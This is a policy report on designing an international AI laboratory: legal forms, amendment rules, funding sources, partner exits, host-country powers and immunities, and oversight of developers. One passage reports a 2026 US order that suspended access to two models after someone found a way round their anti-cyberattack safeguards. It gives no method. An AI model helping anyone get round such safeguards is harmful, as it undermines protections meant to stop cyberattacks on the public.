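Founders can make a company much harder to change through the articles they write. Any shareholder in European XFEL can block a change to its articles by voting against it, whereas a British company can change its articles with 75% of the votes. A joint undertaking can be easier to change than a company like European XFEL, because no single EU government can veto a change, although the Commission can.

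Treaties can be very slow to amend. In 1999 the members of the International Atomic Energy Agency approved an amendment to enlarge its board. The amendment needed acceptance by two thirds of the member states, and 25 years later it had still not entered into force. CERN's convention has a stricter rule, since every member must accept an amendment in writing.

CERN has rarely needed to amend its convention. Its members last revised it in 1971, and they have since built the Large Hadron Collider and admitted many new countries. The convention sets out a broad purpose and lets the council choose the programmes, so most changes need only a vote. The founders of an AI treaty organisation could do the same by leaving hardware, budgets and research priorities to its council.

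A slow amendment process can also protect members. A small country that gives up its own AI project in return for guaranteed access to a joint model will not want the larger partners to be able to withdraw that access by a simple vote. Founders could put voting rights, access to models and the terms for leaving into clauses that need every member's consent to change, and make the remaining rules easy to change. They can do this under any of these forms, although the Council could still rewrite a joint undertaking's founding regulation.

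### Changing the legal form

If new rules are not enough, the members can move the work into a different kind of body, as the SKA's partners did. Work can also move from a treaty organisation to a company. Intelsat, a treaty organisation since 1973, transferred its satellites and business to a private company in 2001, and a small treaty organisation remained to supervise the company's public-service duties.

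The first legal form still limits later choices. A nonprofit can usually transfer its assets to a treaty organisation with a similar public purpose, but it cannot give them to a commercial company whose owners would take the profits. Governments that expect to seek private shareholders within a few years would do better to start with an ordinary company, or at least to settle in advance what a commercial successor would pay for the nonprofit's models and software.

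A conversion also lets partners renegotiate the original terms. Each partner has to consent to the new body or stay out of it, so indispensable partners can ask for more. In the SKA, the indispensable partners were the host countries, because nobody could move the telescope sites. In an AI laboratory, the indispensable partner might be the country with the largest data centre or whoever held the only complete copy of the weights.

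### Starting with a provisional body

CERN, Intelsat and the SKA all began with provisional structures, which allowed useful work to start years before the permanent organisations were ready. Supporters of a provisional AI body can also argue that nobody yet knows which rules a joint laboratory will need, and that running one for a year or two would give negotiators better information than a treaty conference could.

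Critics worry that early members will use this period to secure permanent advantages, and there is some evidence for this. In its early years, the SKA company moved its office to a site next to Jodrell Bank, a British observatory. The partners chose the same site as the permanent headquarters in 2015, before they had agreed on the treaty. CERN's provisional council likewise chose Geneva as the organization's home.

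Provisional arrangements can also last much longer than intended. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main postwar trade treaty, applied provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. Its members could keep many older laws that conflicted with its rules. One of these laws, the American ban on using foreign-built ships in domestic trade, stayed in force under a special exemption from the WTO's rules.

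Intelsat is the best evidence that later changes can come slowly. The United States gave up votes in 1973, but the American company Comsat kept managing the system until 1979, 15 years after Intelsat began. In AI, an early lead that lasted that long could decide who controlled the technology.

Some advantage for founders is reasonable, because they pay before anyone knows whether the project will work. Petropoulos and colleagues would build this advantage into the permanent institution through tiers of membership, which would let a European-led laboratory admit more countries later while protecting its sensitive technology. The tiers make sense for security, but a country in a lower tier would need to know what it had to do to move up.

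A closing date would limit the founders' advantages, but good researchers may not join a laboratory that could shut in three years. Intelsat's founders compromised by setting a deadline of January 1969 for a report on permanent arrangements, while keeping the provisional ones running until the new agreements took effect. An AI body could do the same and also have the founders' extra votes expire on a fixed date, even if the talks had failed. Without such a rule, the members that benefit most from the provisional terms have little reason to finish negotiating.

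There are too few historical cases to settle whether provisional bodies usually give their founders a lasting advantage. Comparing what founders and later members paid, how many votes they held and where the main sites were, before and after each permanent agreement, would provide better evidence. The two AI bodies of 2026 will soon provide some. WAICO's agreement can take effect with only three ratifications, so a few governments could set its contribution scale before most signatories have a vote. EFAI will provide evidence through whether it gives an eighth country that brings as much computing time as a founder the same votes and access to results.

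## Where the money comes from, and what happens when a partner leaves

Governments have to keep paying for the joint body after it opens, whichever legal form they choose. Recent experience only partly supports the claim, made by supporters of a treaty organisation, that a treaty makes those payments more reliable. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, several joint projects have had to decide what to do about a Russian partner, and in 2026 the United States left the World Health Organization (WHO). Most of these arrangements were based on treaties, but some of the expected money still didn't arrive. The bodies that coped best had cash reserves or a rich partner willing to pay more.

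### What an AI body would cost

*A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024), an article for the legal site Lawfare, uses the budgets of 20 existing international organisations to estimate what an AI organisation would cost.

| Task | Estimated cost per year |
|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | $5–50 million |
| Coordinating policy | $50–500 million |
| Enforcing standards | $50–500 million |
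| Managing systemic risks and crises | $100 million–1 billion |
| Joint research | $1–10 billion |
| Sharing benefits | $1–10 billion |

These ranges are wide because the comparisons are loose. The UN's climate science panel spends about $10 million a year, and the partners in the International Space Station spend $3 billion. Curl also doubts that more money would help with every task. A body that enforces standards, for example, would struggle mainly because states with a strong position in AI have little reason to give up control.

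For joint research, money matters much more. Curl thinks a public body may never match the computing power of private companies, and suggests narrower aims. The body could give outside researchers enough computing time for cutting-edge work, which the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, does on about $30 million a year. Or it could study only the risks of AI, which often means testing and adjusting existing models instead of training new ones.

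*CERN for AI*, by Petropoulos and colleagues, proposes a budget of €30–35 billion over three years to secure competitive computing power. The think tank CFG published the paper under its earlier name, the International Center for Future Generations. The budget works out to €10–12 billion a year, more than the top of Curl's range for joint research. Most of the money would come from core contributions by the EU and the member countries.

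The Centre for Future Generations' *EU needs a CERN moment* compares the total to a third of Horizon Europe's seven-year budget, but the laboratory would spend it in three years. If the EU paid half, its share would be €5–6 billion a year, or about two fifths of Horizon Europe's average annual budget. The member countries would have to pay the other half.

Even this is small compared with what the largest companies spend. In early 2026 Alphabet told investors to expect capital spending of $175–185 billion that year, and Amazon expected about $200 billion. At $1.15 to the euro, Alphabet would spend the equivalent of CFG's three-year budget in less than three months. The comparison is a little unfair, since Alphabet and Amazon also build data centres for their cloud customers, which a research laboratory would not need.

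Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading computing cluster will cost about $21 billion in 2028. CFG's budget could pay for one and leave some money for staff and electricity, but it could not also pay for the next cluster, which the laboratory would need within a year or two to keep up.

### Six sources of money

Joint bodies pay their costs in six main ways, and most combine several of them.

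| Source | Examples | What the body can do if the money does not arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Assessed contributions, which the rules require members to pay | CERN, WHO | Record a debt, and suspend votes or services |
| Share capital | European XFEL, FAIR | Demand what the owner agreed to pay, or take its shares |
| Periodic pledges | Gavi, Global Fund | Very little until the donor has signed a grant agreement |
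| In-kind contributions | ITER, FAIR | Wait, or buy the equipment elsewhere |
| Matched EU funds | EuroHPC | Find another state to provide the matching money |
| Sales, fees and licences | Standards bodies | Cut spending |

Assessed contributions are the most predictable source of funding, but governments dislike recurring bills that they do not control. Curl proposes making them more acceptable by charging more to the members that benefit most. The International Maritime Organization charges by the size of a country's merchant fleet, and a joint research body could charge by the number of researchers from each country. At CERN, where 16.1% of personnel are Italian and 9.3% German, Italy would then pay more than Germany despite having a smaller economy. Curl recognizes that countries might game this formula and proposes capping contributions and hiring on merit. An AI laboratory could avoid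 the problem by charging for computing time used.

He also wants some flexibility for members in financial trouble. During its debt crisis in 2011, Greece could not afford both its CERN fees and its own research institutes, so CERN suspended the fees under a new payment plan. For members that simply don't pay, an AI body could cut off computing time or access to models, which would probably hurt them more than losing a vote.

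Periodic pledges can bring in billions, but the latest rounds fell short of their targets. Gavi sought $11.9 billion for 2026–2030 and raised just over $9 billion at its summit in June 2025. The Global Fund sought $18 billion that November and raised $11.34 billion, compared with $15.7 billion three years earlier, although some donors had yet to announce their pledges. Earlier in 2025, the Global Fund also had to take back $1.43 billion from grants it had already agreed, because it could not count on donors to pay everything they had pledged.

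Curl argues that an organisation should be able to carry out its core work even if every voluntary contribution stopped. He also supports proposals by the legal scholar Kristina Daugirdas to require several donors for each project, cap any one donor's share, and decide in advance which conditions donors may attach. EFAI probably could not continue its core work if its private partners left, because it would have public computing time but little money to pay researchers.

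Share capital is the safest source of funding once the owners have paid it in, because a partner that leaves cannot normally demand it back. But it runs out, and no owner has to buy more shares unless it has agreed to.

In-kind contributions are popular with governments because the money goes to their own industry, but they can delay a project. The managers of FAIR, the accelerator company in Darmstadt, assessed the accelerator as 55% complete at the end of 2024, against a planned 67%, and blamed this mainly on slow production in the partner countries. Their assessment appears in PKF Fasselt's *Bericht über die Prüfung des Jahresabschlusses zum 31. Dezember 2024*, the auditor's report on FAIR's accounts. In July 2024 FAIR's Council allowed the managers to spend up to €15 million on cooling equipment that Poland was supposed to provide, and it took a similar decision on €2 million of cables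 from India.

Unlike a magnet, an AI chip that arrives two years late is already outdated. The founders of an AI laboratory should therefore define an in-kind contribution as a set amount of computing power delivered by a set date, and require a partner that misses the deadline to pay cash instead.

Matched EU funds encourage governments to contribute, because the EU adds a euro for each one they spend. But the EU's money may then have to wait for national budgets, as has happened with the gigafactories. Headline figures can also include money the EU had already planned to spend. When the Commission announced €50 billion of public money for AI in February 2025, alongside €150 billion it hoped to attract from private investors, the industry association DigitalEurope told Science|Business that "none of it" was "fresh".

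Few public bodies earn much of their own income. According to Curl, the International Organization for Standardization gets nearly a third of its revenue from royalties on sales of its standards, and the International Telecommunication Union gets about a fifth of its budget from fees and publications. Research laboratories usually earn a tiny share. In 2024, European XFEL earned twelve times as much from interest on its bank deposits as from sales. Its sales, including its guest house, were €0.46 million, and it received €155 million in contributions.

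An AI laboratory would have more to sell, but its own researchers could not use any computing time it sold. Curl suggests that a body enforcing standards could charge for audits. If about 45 leading companies each paid $200,000 a year, it would earn roughly $9 million. This would cover a small secretariat, but only if member states passed laws requiring the audits.

### What the rules allowed

Russia and the United States had different legal positions in the five bodies below, so the comparison is more useful than a count of who stayed and who left.

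| Body | Partner | Legal position | Rules on leaving or removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| European XFEL | Russia | Shareholder in a company, with a convention between governments | No withdrawal before the end of 2026; the others can remove a shareholder that is over three years behind with payments |
| FAIR | Russia | Shareholder in a company, with a convention between governments | FAIR's lawyers see no present ground for removal |
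| CERN | Russia | Not a member; an observer with a cooperation agreement | CERN could end the agreement when its term expired |
| ITER | Russia | Full member under the treaty | Members may leave but still owe their share of construction; the treaty has no procedure for expulsion |
| WHO | United States | Full member under the treaty | The treaty says nothing about leaving; the United States reserved the right to do so when it joined |

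### Russia at two companies

Russia twice agreed to help fill funding gaps at European XFEL. Under the 2009 convention, it agreed to pay €250 million, or 23.1% of construction costs. This filled a gap left by countries such as Spain and Italy, which had pulled back after the financial crisis (Cramer, *Russia’s invasion has upended the politics of Europe’s largest research facilities*). By July 2011, further cuts by member countries had left the project €150 million short (Banks, 2011, *Funding shortfall hits European X-ray laser facility*). Russia pledged €50 million of that, and Germany was expected to pay most of the rest. The extra money probably explains why Russia's stake later rose to 26%.

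This episode shows that a convention does not guarantee funding. Governments had promised to give their shareholders the money they owed, and some cut their contributions within two years.

Russia at first kept paying for European XFEL after invading Ukraine. The company's *Lagebericht für das Geschäftsjahr 2023* records that the Russian shareholder, the Kurchatov Institute, had so far met its obligations, and that all the shareholders together were only €2.2 million short for that year. Meanwhile, because of EU sanctions, the company did not let users from Russian institutions use the laser.

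The convention could not restore the payments, which stopped because the Kurchatov Institute had been sending its money through Gazprombank, a bank the United States sanctioned in late 2024. According to European XFEL's accounts for that year, the Russian contribution was ready to send and a legal opinion found the transfer lawful under European rules at the time, but the company and its bank had not found a safe way to receive it. Shareholders had paid only 82% of their contributions for 2024. The company also wrote down the debt of one unnamed shareholder, which raised its other operating expenses by €25.9 million. The missing 18% of a €150 million budget would be €27 million, close to that increase, so the shareholder was very probably Russia.

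European XFEL could absorb the missing contributions because it held €133 million in unspent operating funds at the end of 2024, equal to about ten months of its 2025 budget. Its managers expected its cash to cover the shortfall through 2026, and Germany had described how it would help if necessary. Russia kept its votes throughout, including its veto over the budget, so the other owners needed its support to pass the 2025 budget.

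FAIR had fewer options for cutting ties with Russia. On 17 March 2022 its European shareholders suspended cooperation with Russia and froze all joint activities, according to FAIR (2022). The company cancelled its contracts with Russian suppliers under EU sanctions and ordered replacements, mainly in Europe. But the Russian state nuclear company Rosatom still owns 17.4% of FAIR. FAIR says the convention and the company agreement remain valid.

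Rosatom resumed its contributions in 2023, but PKF Fasselt's report shows that they were below its share of the cash FAIR needed. Rosatom contributed €7.7 million in 2024. It had not agreed to pay its part of a cost increase from 2019, about €74 million in 2023 prices, and had promised nothing towards starting up or running the accelerator. FAIR's managers warned that sanctions on banks might soon stop payments altogether.

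Germany has covered most of FAIR's rising costs, including a further €518 million that was partly to fill the gap left by Russia. FAIR is also opening in stages, with the first experiments planned for 2027, instead of waiting until the whole facility is funded. No sanctions prevented India from paying, but at the end of 2024 it had still not confirmed about €65 million of its share of the extra costs. FAIR's funding problems therefore come partly from rising costs, which partners resist paying whether or not they are at war.

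### Russia at two treaty bodies

CERN ended its cooperation with Russia much more cleanly. Its Council tightened restrictions in March 2022 and decided that June to end it, as Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024) recounts. The agreement with Russia expired on 30 November 2024. In 2022 CERN also suspended joint conferences and committee work with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research near Moscow, but it kept its agreement with the institute, which it treats as an international organisation.

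Russia had been paying about 2.3 million Swiss francs a year, or 4.5% of the running costs of the experiments at CERN's main collider, according to The Moscow Times' *Some 500 Scientists to Be Impacted* (2024). Russia had also promised 40 million francs towards an upgrade. Member states took over the yearly payments, CERN agreed to cover the upgrade, and a CERN spokesman expected no delay.

European Pravda's *The unpeaceful atom* (2026), an article from a Ukrainian news outlet, uses CERN as evidence that other projects could restrict cooperation with Russia too. It concedes that CERN and ITER have different contracts and governance. The difference is large because Russia was never a member of CERN, so it had no vote on the decision to restrict cooperation, and CERN's members did not have to expel anyone. CERN's treaty helped the members act together, but the case doesn't show whether a treaty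 can stop a member from leaving. Earlier departures are better evidence. Yugoslavia left CERN in 1961 and Spain in 1969, both largely because of the cost, and Spain returned in 1983.

Russia is still a full member of ITER, the fusion project in France. It owes about 9% of the construction, nearly all in kind, and has kept delivering. In late 2022, months after invading Ukraine, it shipped a large magnet coil to France. The other members have therefore not had to cover a large Russian shortfall.

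The treaty partly explains this, because a member that left would still owe its share of construction. But Russia also had practical reasons to stay. If it left, it would lose access to the results of work it had already paid for, and its partners needed Russian parts that would have taken years to replace. The United States, bound by the same treaty, fell behind on its cash payments to ITER in the late 2010s because Congress did not provide the money, and ITER could not force Congress to pay.

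### The United States and the World Health Organization

The American withdrawal from WHO tests the treaty argument more directly, because a full member decided to stop paying. When the United States joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to leave with one year's notice, provided the country paid what it owed for the current financial year. President Trump gave notice in January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. By then the United States owed about $260 million in assessed contributions for 2024 and 2025, which WHO had no practical way to collect.

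The unpaid bill was only a small part of the loss. The United States had given WHO about $1.3 billion in 2022–23, and only around $220 million of that was assessed. The rest was voluntary, so the treaty did not protect it. According to Curl, voluntary contributions make up more than 75% of WHO's whole budget.

Other members covered some of the gap by agreeing in May 2025 to raise their assessed contributions by 20%. WHO dealt with much of the rest by cutting its planned budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion and setting out to reduce its staff by about a quarter.

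Gavi, a foundation with no treaty, lost its American funding in the same year. WHO's treaty gave it a notice period and a legal claim to the money owed, which Gavi lacked, but neither produced any cash from a government that had decided not to pay. A treaty is more useful with a government that wants to keep its promises and needs a legal reason to put them ahead of other spending.

Rules that make it hard for a partner to leave usually also make it hard for the others to remove one, a drawback that supporters of such rules mention less often. At both German companies, the other governments still have a partner whose scientists or suppliers they cannot work with and whose shares they cannot simply take.

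### A worked example

The five states from the earlier example own a €10 billion AI company in shares of 40%, 20%, 20%, 10% and 10%. Suppose they agree to pay in two equal instalments, and B, which holds 20%, leaves after the first. B has paid €1 billion, and another €1 billion remains unpaid. The table shows how much each of the others would have to add, in millions of euros.

| State | Planned payment | Share of the gap | If they must also refund B's €1 billion | If A refuses to help and B gets no refund |
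|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 0 |
| C | 2,000 | 250 | 500 | 500 |
| D | 1,000 | 125 | 250 | 250 |
| E | 1,000 | 125 | 250 | 250 |

In the simplest case, each remaining state pays 12.5% more than it planned, which is unpleasant but probably manageable. If the articles entitle B to its money back, the increase doubles to 25%. European XFEL avoids this by paying a departing shareholder only the face value of its shares, and an AI company could do the same.

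The increase for C, D and E is also 25% if A decides not to contribute. One of them might then leave too, leaving the rest with a still larger gap to cover. It therefore helps to have an owner like Germany, which had the money and wanted to protect a facility in Germany. A company without such an owner would need to save more in advance.

B's exit also changes who controls the company. If the others take over B's shares in proportion to their own, A holds 50%, C 25%, and D and E 12.5% each. Major decisions require 75%, so A can now pass them with either C alone or D and E together, one partner fewer than before. The smaller owners would pay more and have less power to stop A.

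The owners could also accept a smaller company. A data centre can open with 10% fewer chips, as FAIR is opening with fewer experiments. Losing funding halfway through a training run would do more damage, so the owners should have the full cost of each run in the bank before it starts.

The founders can limit the damage by writing several rules into a treaty or a shareholders' agreement. They could copy ITER and make a departing partner pay its remaining share of construction, backed by a bank guarantee so that the company does not have to sue a government. They could keep a reserve worth several months of spending, although managers will be tempted to spend it on chips. They could suspend the votes of a partner whose money is more than, say, six months late, even if sanctions caused the delay. And they should cap what each remaining owner can be asked to add, because the finance ministries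 of D and E are unlikely to accept responsibility for everyone else's unpaid bills.

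## What legal power the host country keeps

A host country can disrupt a joint laboratory without leaving it or withholding any money, because its courts, police and ministries have power over what happens on its territory. Immunities remove much of this power, and supporters of a treaty organisation argue that they solve the problem, but a body founded under national law can obtain many of them too. Neither kind of body can use immunities to prevent a foreign government from stopping its supply of chips.

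### What ordinary law lets a host do

The table compares a laboratory under national law with a treaty organisation that has the usual immunities, though these vary.

| Host's power | What it could mean for an AI laboratory | Do the usual immunities prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | A judge orders it to stop using certain training data, or lets a creditor seize chips | Mostly, but often not in commercial disputes |
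| Tax | It pays tax on chips, buildings and any profit | Mostly |
| Employment and immigration law | Courts can overturn dismissals, and foreign researchers need permits | Mostly, but the host still controls its border |
| Insolvency | An administrator sells the chips and the model weights to pay creditors | Usually |
| Searches | Police copy weights and data | Yes |
| Sanctions | The laboratory may not accept money or staff from a member state | Only if the host has agreed to exempt it |
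| Export controls | It may not send weights abroad or show them to foreign staff | Only if the host has agreed to exempt it |
| Emergency powers | A minister takes over major decisions or requisitions computers | Usually, if the host respects them |

Model weights are harder to protect than chips. A host government that takes chips has to remove them or occupy the building, and the chips' owner can claim compensation. During a search, officials could copy the weights and leave the originals in place, and compensation would not make the weights secret again. The same is true of training data, which might include medical records that other members had supplied under their own privacy laws.

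If the company became insolvent, its members could lose a model they had paid for. An administrator has to raise money for the creditors, so might sell the weights to a private buyer. In Germany, the administrator can also refuse to continue many of the insolvent company's unfinished contracts, possibly including the licences that gave members access.

Governments sometimes use emergency powers against companies. In September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law on essential goods to take control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner. It suspended the order in November, after China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory and carmakers warned of shortages. A government would probably be more reluctant to do this to a company owned by its allies, but it would have the same legal power.

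### How immunities work, and where they stop

An organisation with immunity must still obey local law, but the host's courts and police cannot enforce that law against it unless it waives the immunity. Suppliers often insist on a waiver or an arbitration clause because they would otherwise have no way to collect an unpaid bill.

The US Supreme Court narrowed this protection in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019). The International Finance Corporation (IFC), a treaty organisation in Washington that works alongside the World Bank, lent $450 million in 2008 towards a coal-fired power station in Gujarat, India. Local farmers and fishermen sued it in Washington in 2015 over pollution. The lower courts dismissed the case because they considered the IFC almost completely immune.

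The dispute was about a 1945 law, the International Organizations Immunities Act, which gives international organisations the "same immunity from suit" as foreign governments. In 1945 foreign governments had almost complete immunity. In 1952 the United States stopped recognising immunity for their commercial activities, and Congress wrote that exception into law in 1976. The Supreme Court held 7–1 that the immunity of international organisations had narrowed in the same way. Its judgment, reproduced by FindLaw, describes an activity as commercial if it is a type that private parties engage in. An AI laboratory that bought chips and sold access to its models would almost certainly meet that description.

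The villagers still lost when the D.C. Circuit (2021), the federal appeals court in Washington, dismissed their case because the conduct that harmed them had taken place in India. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case again in April 2022, according to SCOTUSblog's *Jam v. International Finance Corporation*. An organisation that trained and sold its models in Virginia could not argue that its conduct took place abroad if a customer there sued it.

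An organisation's founders can write complete immunity into its treaty, as the International Monetary Fund's did. But Perkins and Pei (2019) warn in *Jam v. International Finance Corp* that American courts might not apply such a clause until Congress passes a law to implement it. The 1945 Act also lets the president limit or withdraw one organisation's immunities, and presidents have withheld some from Interpol and Intelsat. The *Jam* ruling did not weaken the Act's separate protection of property from searches, which matters more for protecting model weights than immunity from lawsuits does.

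Immunities also bind only the countries that have agreed to them. In 2025 the United States, which is not a member of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, sanctioned the court's prosecutor. He reportedly lost access to his Microsoft email account, although Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court. The Netherlands had granted the court broad immunities, but these could not require an American company to ignore American law.

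### Immunities without a treaty

The Global Fund, a health foundation, obtained immunities one country at a time. Its founders set it up as a Swiss foundation in 2002 so that it could work quickly. A federal authority supervised it like other Swiss foundations (Jus Cogens, 2006). In June 2003 its board asked Switzerland for the immunities of an international organisation (Global Fund's *Legal Status Update*, 2003). Eighteen months later the Fund and Switzerland signed a headquarters agreement, which set out the privileges the Fund would have on Swiss territory. Global Fund's *Headquarters Agreement signed with Swiss Government* (2004) describes these as similar to those of international organisations.

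The United States extended its 1945 Act to the Fund by executive order in January 2006, according to doc.surf's encyclopedia entry *The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria*. By then the Fund was supporting programmes in more than 100 other countries, where neither grant applied. In December 2009 its board asked governments to protect the Fund by national law or by joining a common agreement on its immunities (Global Fund, 2009). That agreement is a treaty, and it took effect only in April 2019 (Global Fund, 2019). The Fund, a foundation that had avoided a treaty to save time, waited more than nine years for this one but could keep working in the meantime.

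The Swiss Federal Assembly's *Federal Act on the Privileges, Immunities and Facilities* (2007) covers treaty organisations and several other kinds of body, including a broad category called "other international bodies". Bodies in this category can receive every privilege in the Act under the Swiss Federal Council's *Host State Ordinance*. The government considers a body's structure, its links with states and international organisations, its role in international relations and its prominence.

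Two nonprofits with such agreements are the Medicines Patent Pool, which negotiates licences to make cheaper medicines, and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, which mediates in armed conflicts. Medicus Mundi Switzerland's *Federal Council concludes privileges and immunities agreement with Medicines Patent Pool* dates the Pool's agreement to February 2018. The Centre's agreement, which it published (Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, 2022), guarantees its freedom of action and makes its archives and documents inviolable, so the Swiss authorities may not search them.

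A nonprofit AI laboratory founded by several governments would have a good case for similar treatment, while a company that mainly sold access to its models would have a weaker one. In either case, the agreement should list model weights and training data among the protected archives, because a clause written for documents might not cover them.

### The June 2026 export-control order

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours, as the law professor Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

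The government was worried that someone had found a way round the safeguards that stop Fable from helping with cyberattacks. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The department lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

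The department used an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires a company to get an export licence, without public consultation. Officials had often sent such letters to chip suppliers, but this was the first time they used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The legal basis was uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a foreigner's question probably does not export the model, because the user never receives the weights. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the government withdrew the order a week later. A host country can therefore cut off foreign users for weeks before a court decides whether it had the right to do so.

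A joint laboratory would be more exposed to an order like this one than Anthropic was, because its members would probably want copies of the weights. Rozenshtein considers weights "the cleanest fit" for export controls, so the government's legal position would be stronger. Such an order would also make it hard for the laboratory to keep working. If five countries each supplied a fifth of the researchers to a laboratory in the United States, the order would lock out up to four fifths of them, though permanent residents would be exempt. Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, points out that foreign nationals helped to build and maintain Anthropic's models too.

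The order has also affected other developers. At the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on 26 June, and it received approval for a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies now need permission in practice, although the administration calls its framework voluntary. The framework is still secret. One of the unknowns Conner (2026) lists in *The Many Open Questions* is whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Any government invited to join a laboratory in the United States would want to know this before paying to take part.

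Other hosts have similar powers. EU law allows a member state to block exports of sensitive technology on grounds of public security, even if the technology is not on the EU's control list. A laboratory in Germany could therefore need the German government's permission to send weights to a Canadian or Japanese member. A treaty could oblige the host to give that permission, and its partners could go to arbitration if it refused. That would be better than having no promise, but a tribunal would be unlikely to decide within three weeks.

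### Imported chips

A laboratory moved out of the United States would still depend on American export policy. The Commerce Department can send an "is informed" letter to a chip supplier as well as to an AI developer, and it sent one to Nvidia in 2025 about sales to China, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* explains that controls are also easier to enforce on chips than on software, because officials can track hardware by serial number.

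In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped exports of advanced AI chips to most countries, including some US allies. It exempted 18 partners, including France and Germany, but not Poland or Switzerland. The Trump administration rescinded it that May, before companies had to comply. If the rule had stayed in place, a laboratory in Geneva could have been short of chips even with every immunity that Swiss law offers.

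A treaty among the members would not change this unless the United States joined it and promised to supply chips. The laboratory's existing chips would keep working, so it would not have to stop at once, but it would fall behind as competitors bought newer ones. It could buy spare chips early or use suppliers in several countries. Its members might also bargain with the United States, since American chip companies depend on Dutch machines and Asian factories.

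### Ways to limit the host's power

Placing sites in several countries would prevent any one host from shutting down the whole laboratory. If one of three equal data centres closed, the other two could still answer two thirds of the usual number of questions, but might not be able to finish a large training run. The sites would also have to use different suppliers, because American cloud companies must obey American orders to hand over data they control, even data stored in Europe.

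Giving every member a copy of the weights protects access better than any legal promise if the copies arrive before a dispute begins, because a host cannot recall a file from another country's computers. But each copy also gives another government an opportunity to take the weights. If each of five governments independently had a 5% chance over ten years of seizing the copy on its territory, the chance of losing all five copies would be about one in three million. The chance that at least one government would seize its copy would be 23%, compared with 5% for a single copy.

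MacAskill's plan to encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders would reduce that risk, because seizing one member's computers would not by itself yield usable weights. The protection is weaker wherever the model is running, because the chips have to use the decrypted weights. A member with a complete copy would still need enough chips to run it.

Arbitration suits disputes about tax, customs duties or unpaid bills, where money is an adequate remedy. Courts in most countries will enforce an arbitration award in a commercial case. Arbitration is much less useful when a host country has copied model weights or blocked access during a crisis, because cases against governments often take years.

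A neutral seat would protect the laboratory's head office and records, but the chips would remain under the law of whichever country they were in, so the location of the largest data centre matters more than the seat. A seat in Geneva makes most sense for a body with little hardware, such as one that funds research or coordinates testing. Neutral countries also impose sanctions, as Switzerland did when it adopted the EU's measures against Russia within days of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

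### Why some exposure is useful

The laws that let a host country interfere with an organisation also protect people who have no vote in it. The IFC's own auditors had criticised its supervision of the power station in Gujarat, but after seven years of litigation no court had decided whether the IFC owed the villagers anything. The United Nations used its immunity to defeat a lawsuit over the cholera epidemic that killed almost 10,000 people in Haiti after its peacekeepers brought the disease there in 2010. An AI laboratory with complete immunity could leave an unfairly dismissed researcher, a neighbour of its data centre or a person harmed by its model with no court to go to.

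Defenders of immunity can answer that many organisations waive it for certain claims or agree to other ways of settling disputes, as Justice Stephen Breyer noted in his *Jam* dissent. CERN's staff, for example, can take employment complaints to an international tribunal. These arrangements work reasonably well for employees and suppliers, but they often leave out people who have no contract with the organisation.

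Safety is also an argument for leaving the host some power. If a laboratory's managers were about to release a dangerous model, the host could probably act faster than a council of member states. Anthropic objected to the June order but said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

The institution therefore needs narrower immunities than the United Nations has. The founders could protect model weights, data and foreign researchers' access, and leave claims about injuries, safety and contracts to ordinary courts. They could also let the host suspend a model's release for a few weeks on stated safety grounds, subject to a quick review by independent experts. The host would have no right to copy the weights or to keep using the model while the other members could not.

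## Whether a body without a treaty can oversee AI developers and states

A government can inspect an AI laboratory on its own territory and stop it from releasing a dangerous model, but most governments have no leading developer at home. To oversee one abroad, they need its consent, some control over its business with them, or the help of its home government. Supporters of bodies without a treaty argue that these means are enough to start with. Critics reply that a government that sees AI as a source of military power will admit foreign inspectors only if a treaty binds its rivals to do the same.

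### Five parts of oversight

The disagreement covers only some of what an overseer does.

| Activity | What a contract can do | What national law can do | What may need a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | Bind developers that sign | Bind every developer in the country or selling there | Obliging states to adopt the standards |
| Obtaining information | Let a developer share it voluntarily | Require reports and punish false ones | Obliging states to report on their own systems |
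| Testing models | Give access before release | Make testing a condition of release | Letting foreign inspectors in when the home government objects |
| Certifying | Let a developer buy an assessment | Make the certificate a condition of sale | Obliging states to recognise one another's certificates |
| Imposing consequences | End a service or award damages | Fine a company or ban its product | Obliging states to act against another state |

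Suppose five countries set up a nonprofit to check a new model from a company in California. The nonprofit can write its tests without anyone's permission, and once the model is on sale it can run many of them as a customer. It needs the company's consent to test the model before then, unless American law requires such tests. If the model fails, the five countries can ban it at home under their own laws. They can't send inspectors into the company's data centre if both the company and the US government refuse.

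A treaty would not remove the need for national law. The United States accepts international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but Congress still had to pass a law in 1998 to let the inspectors into private factories, with a warrant if the owner objects.

### ICANN's contracts

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian nonprofit founded in 1998, shows how much a body can oversee through contracts alone. Every internet ending, such as .org, has a registry, an organisation that lists the names that use it. Computers find the registry through a master list called the root zone, which ICANN coordinates.

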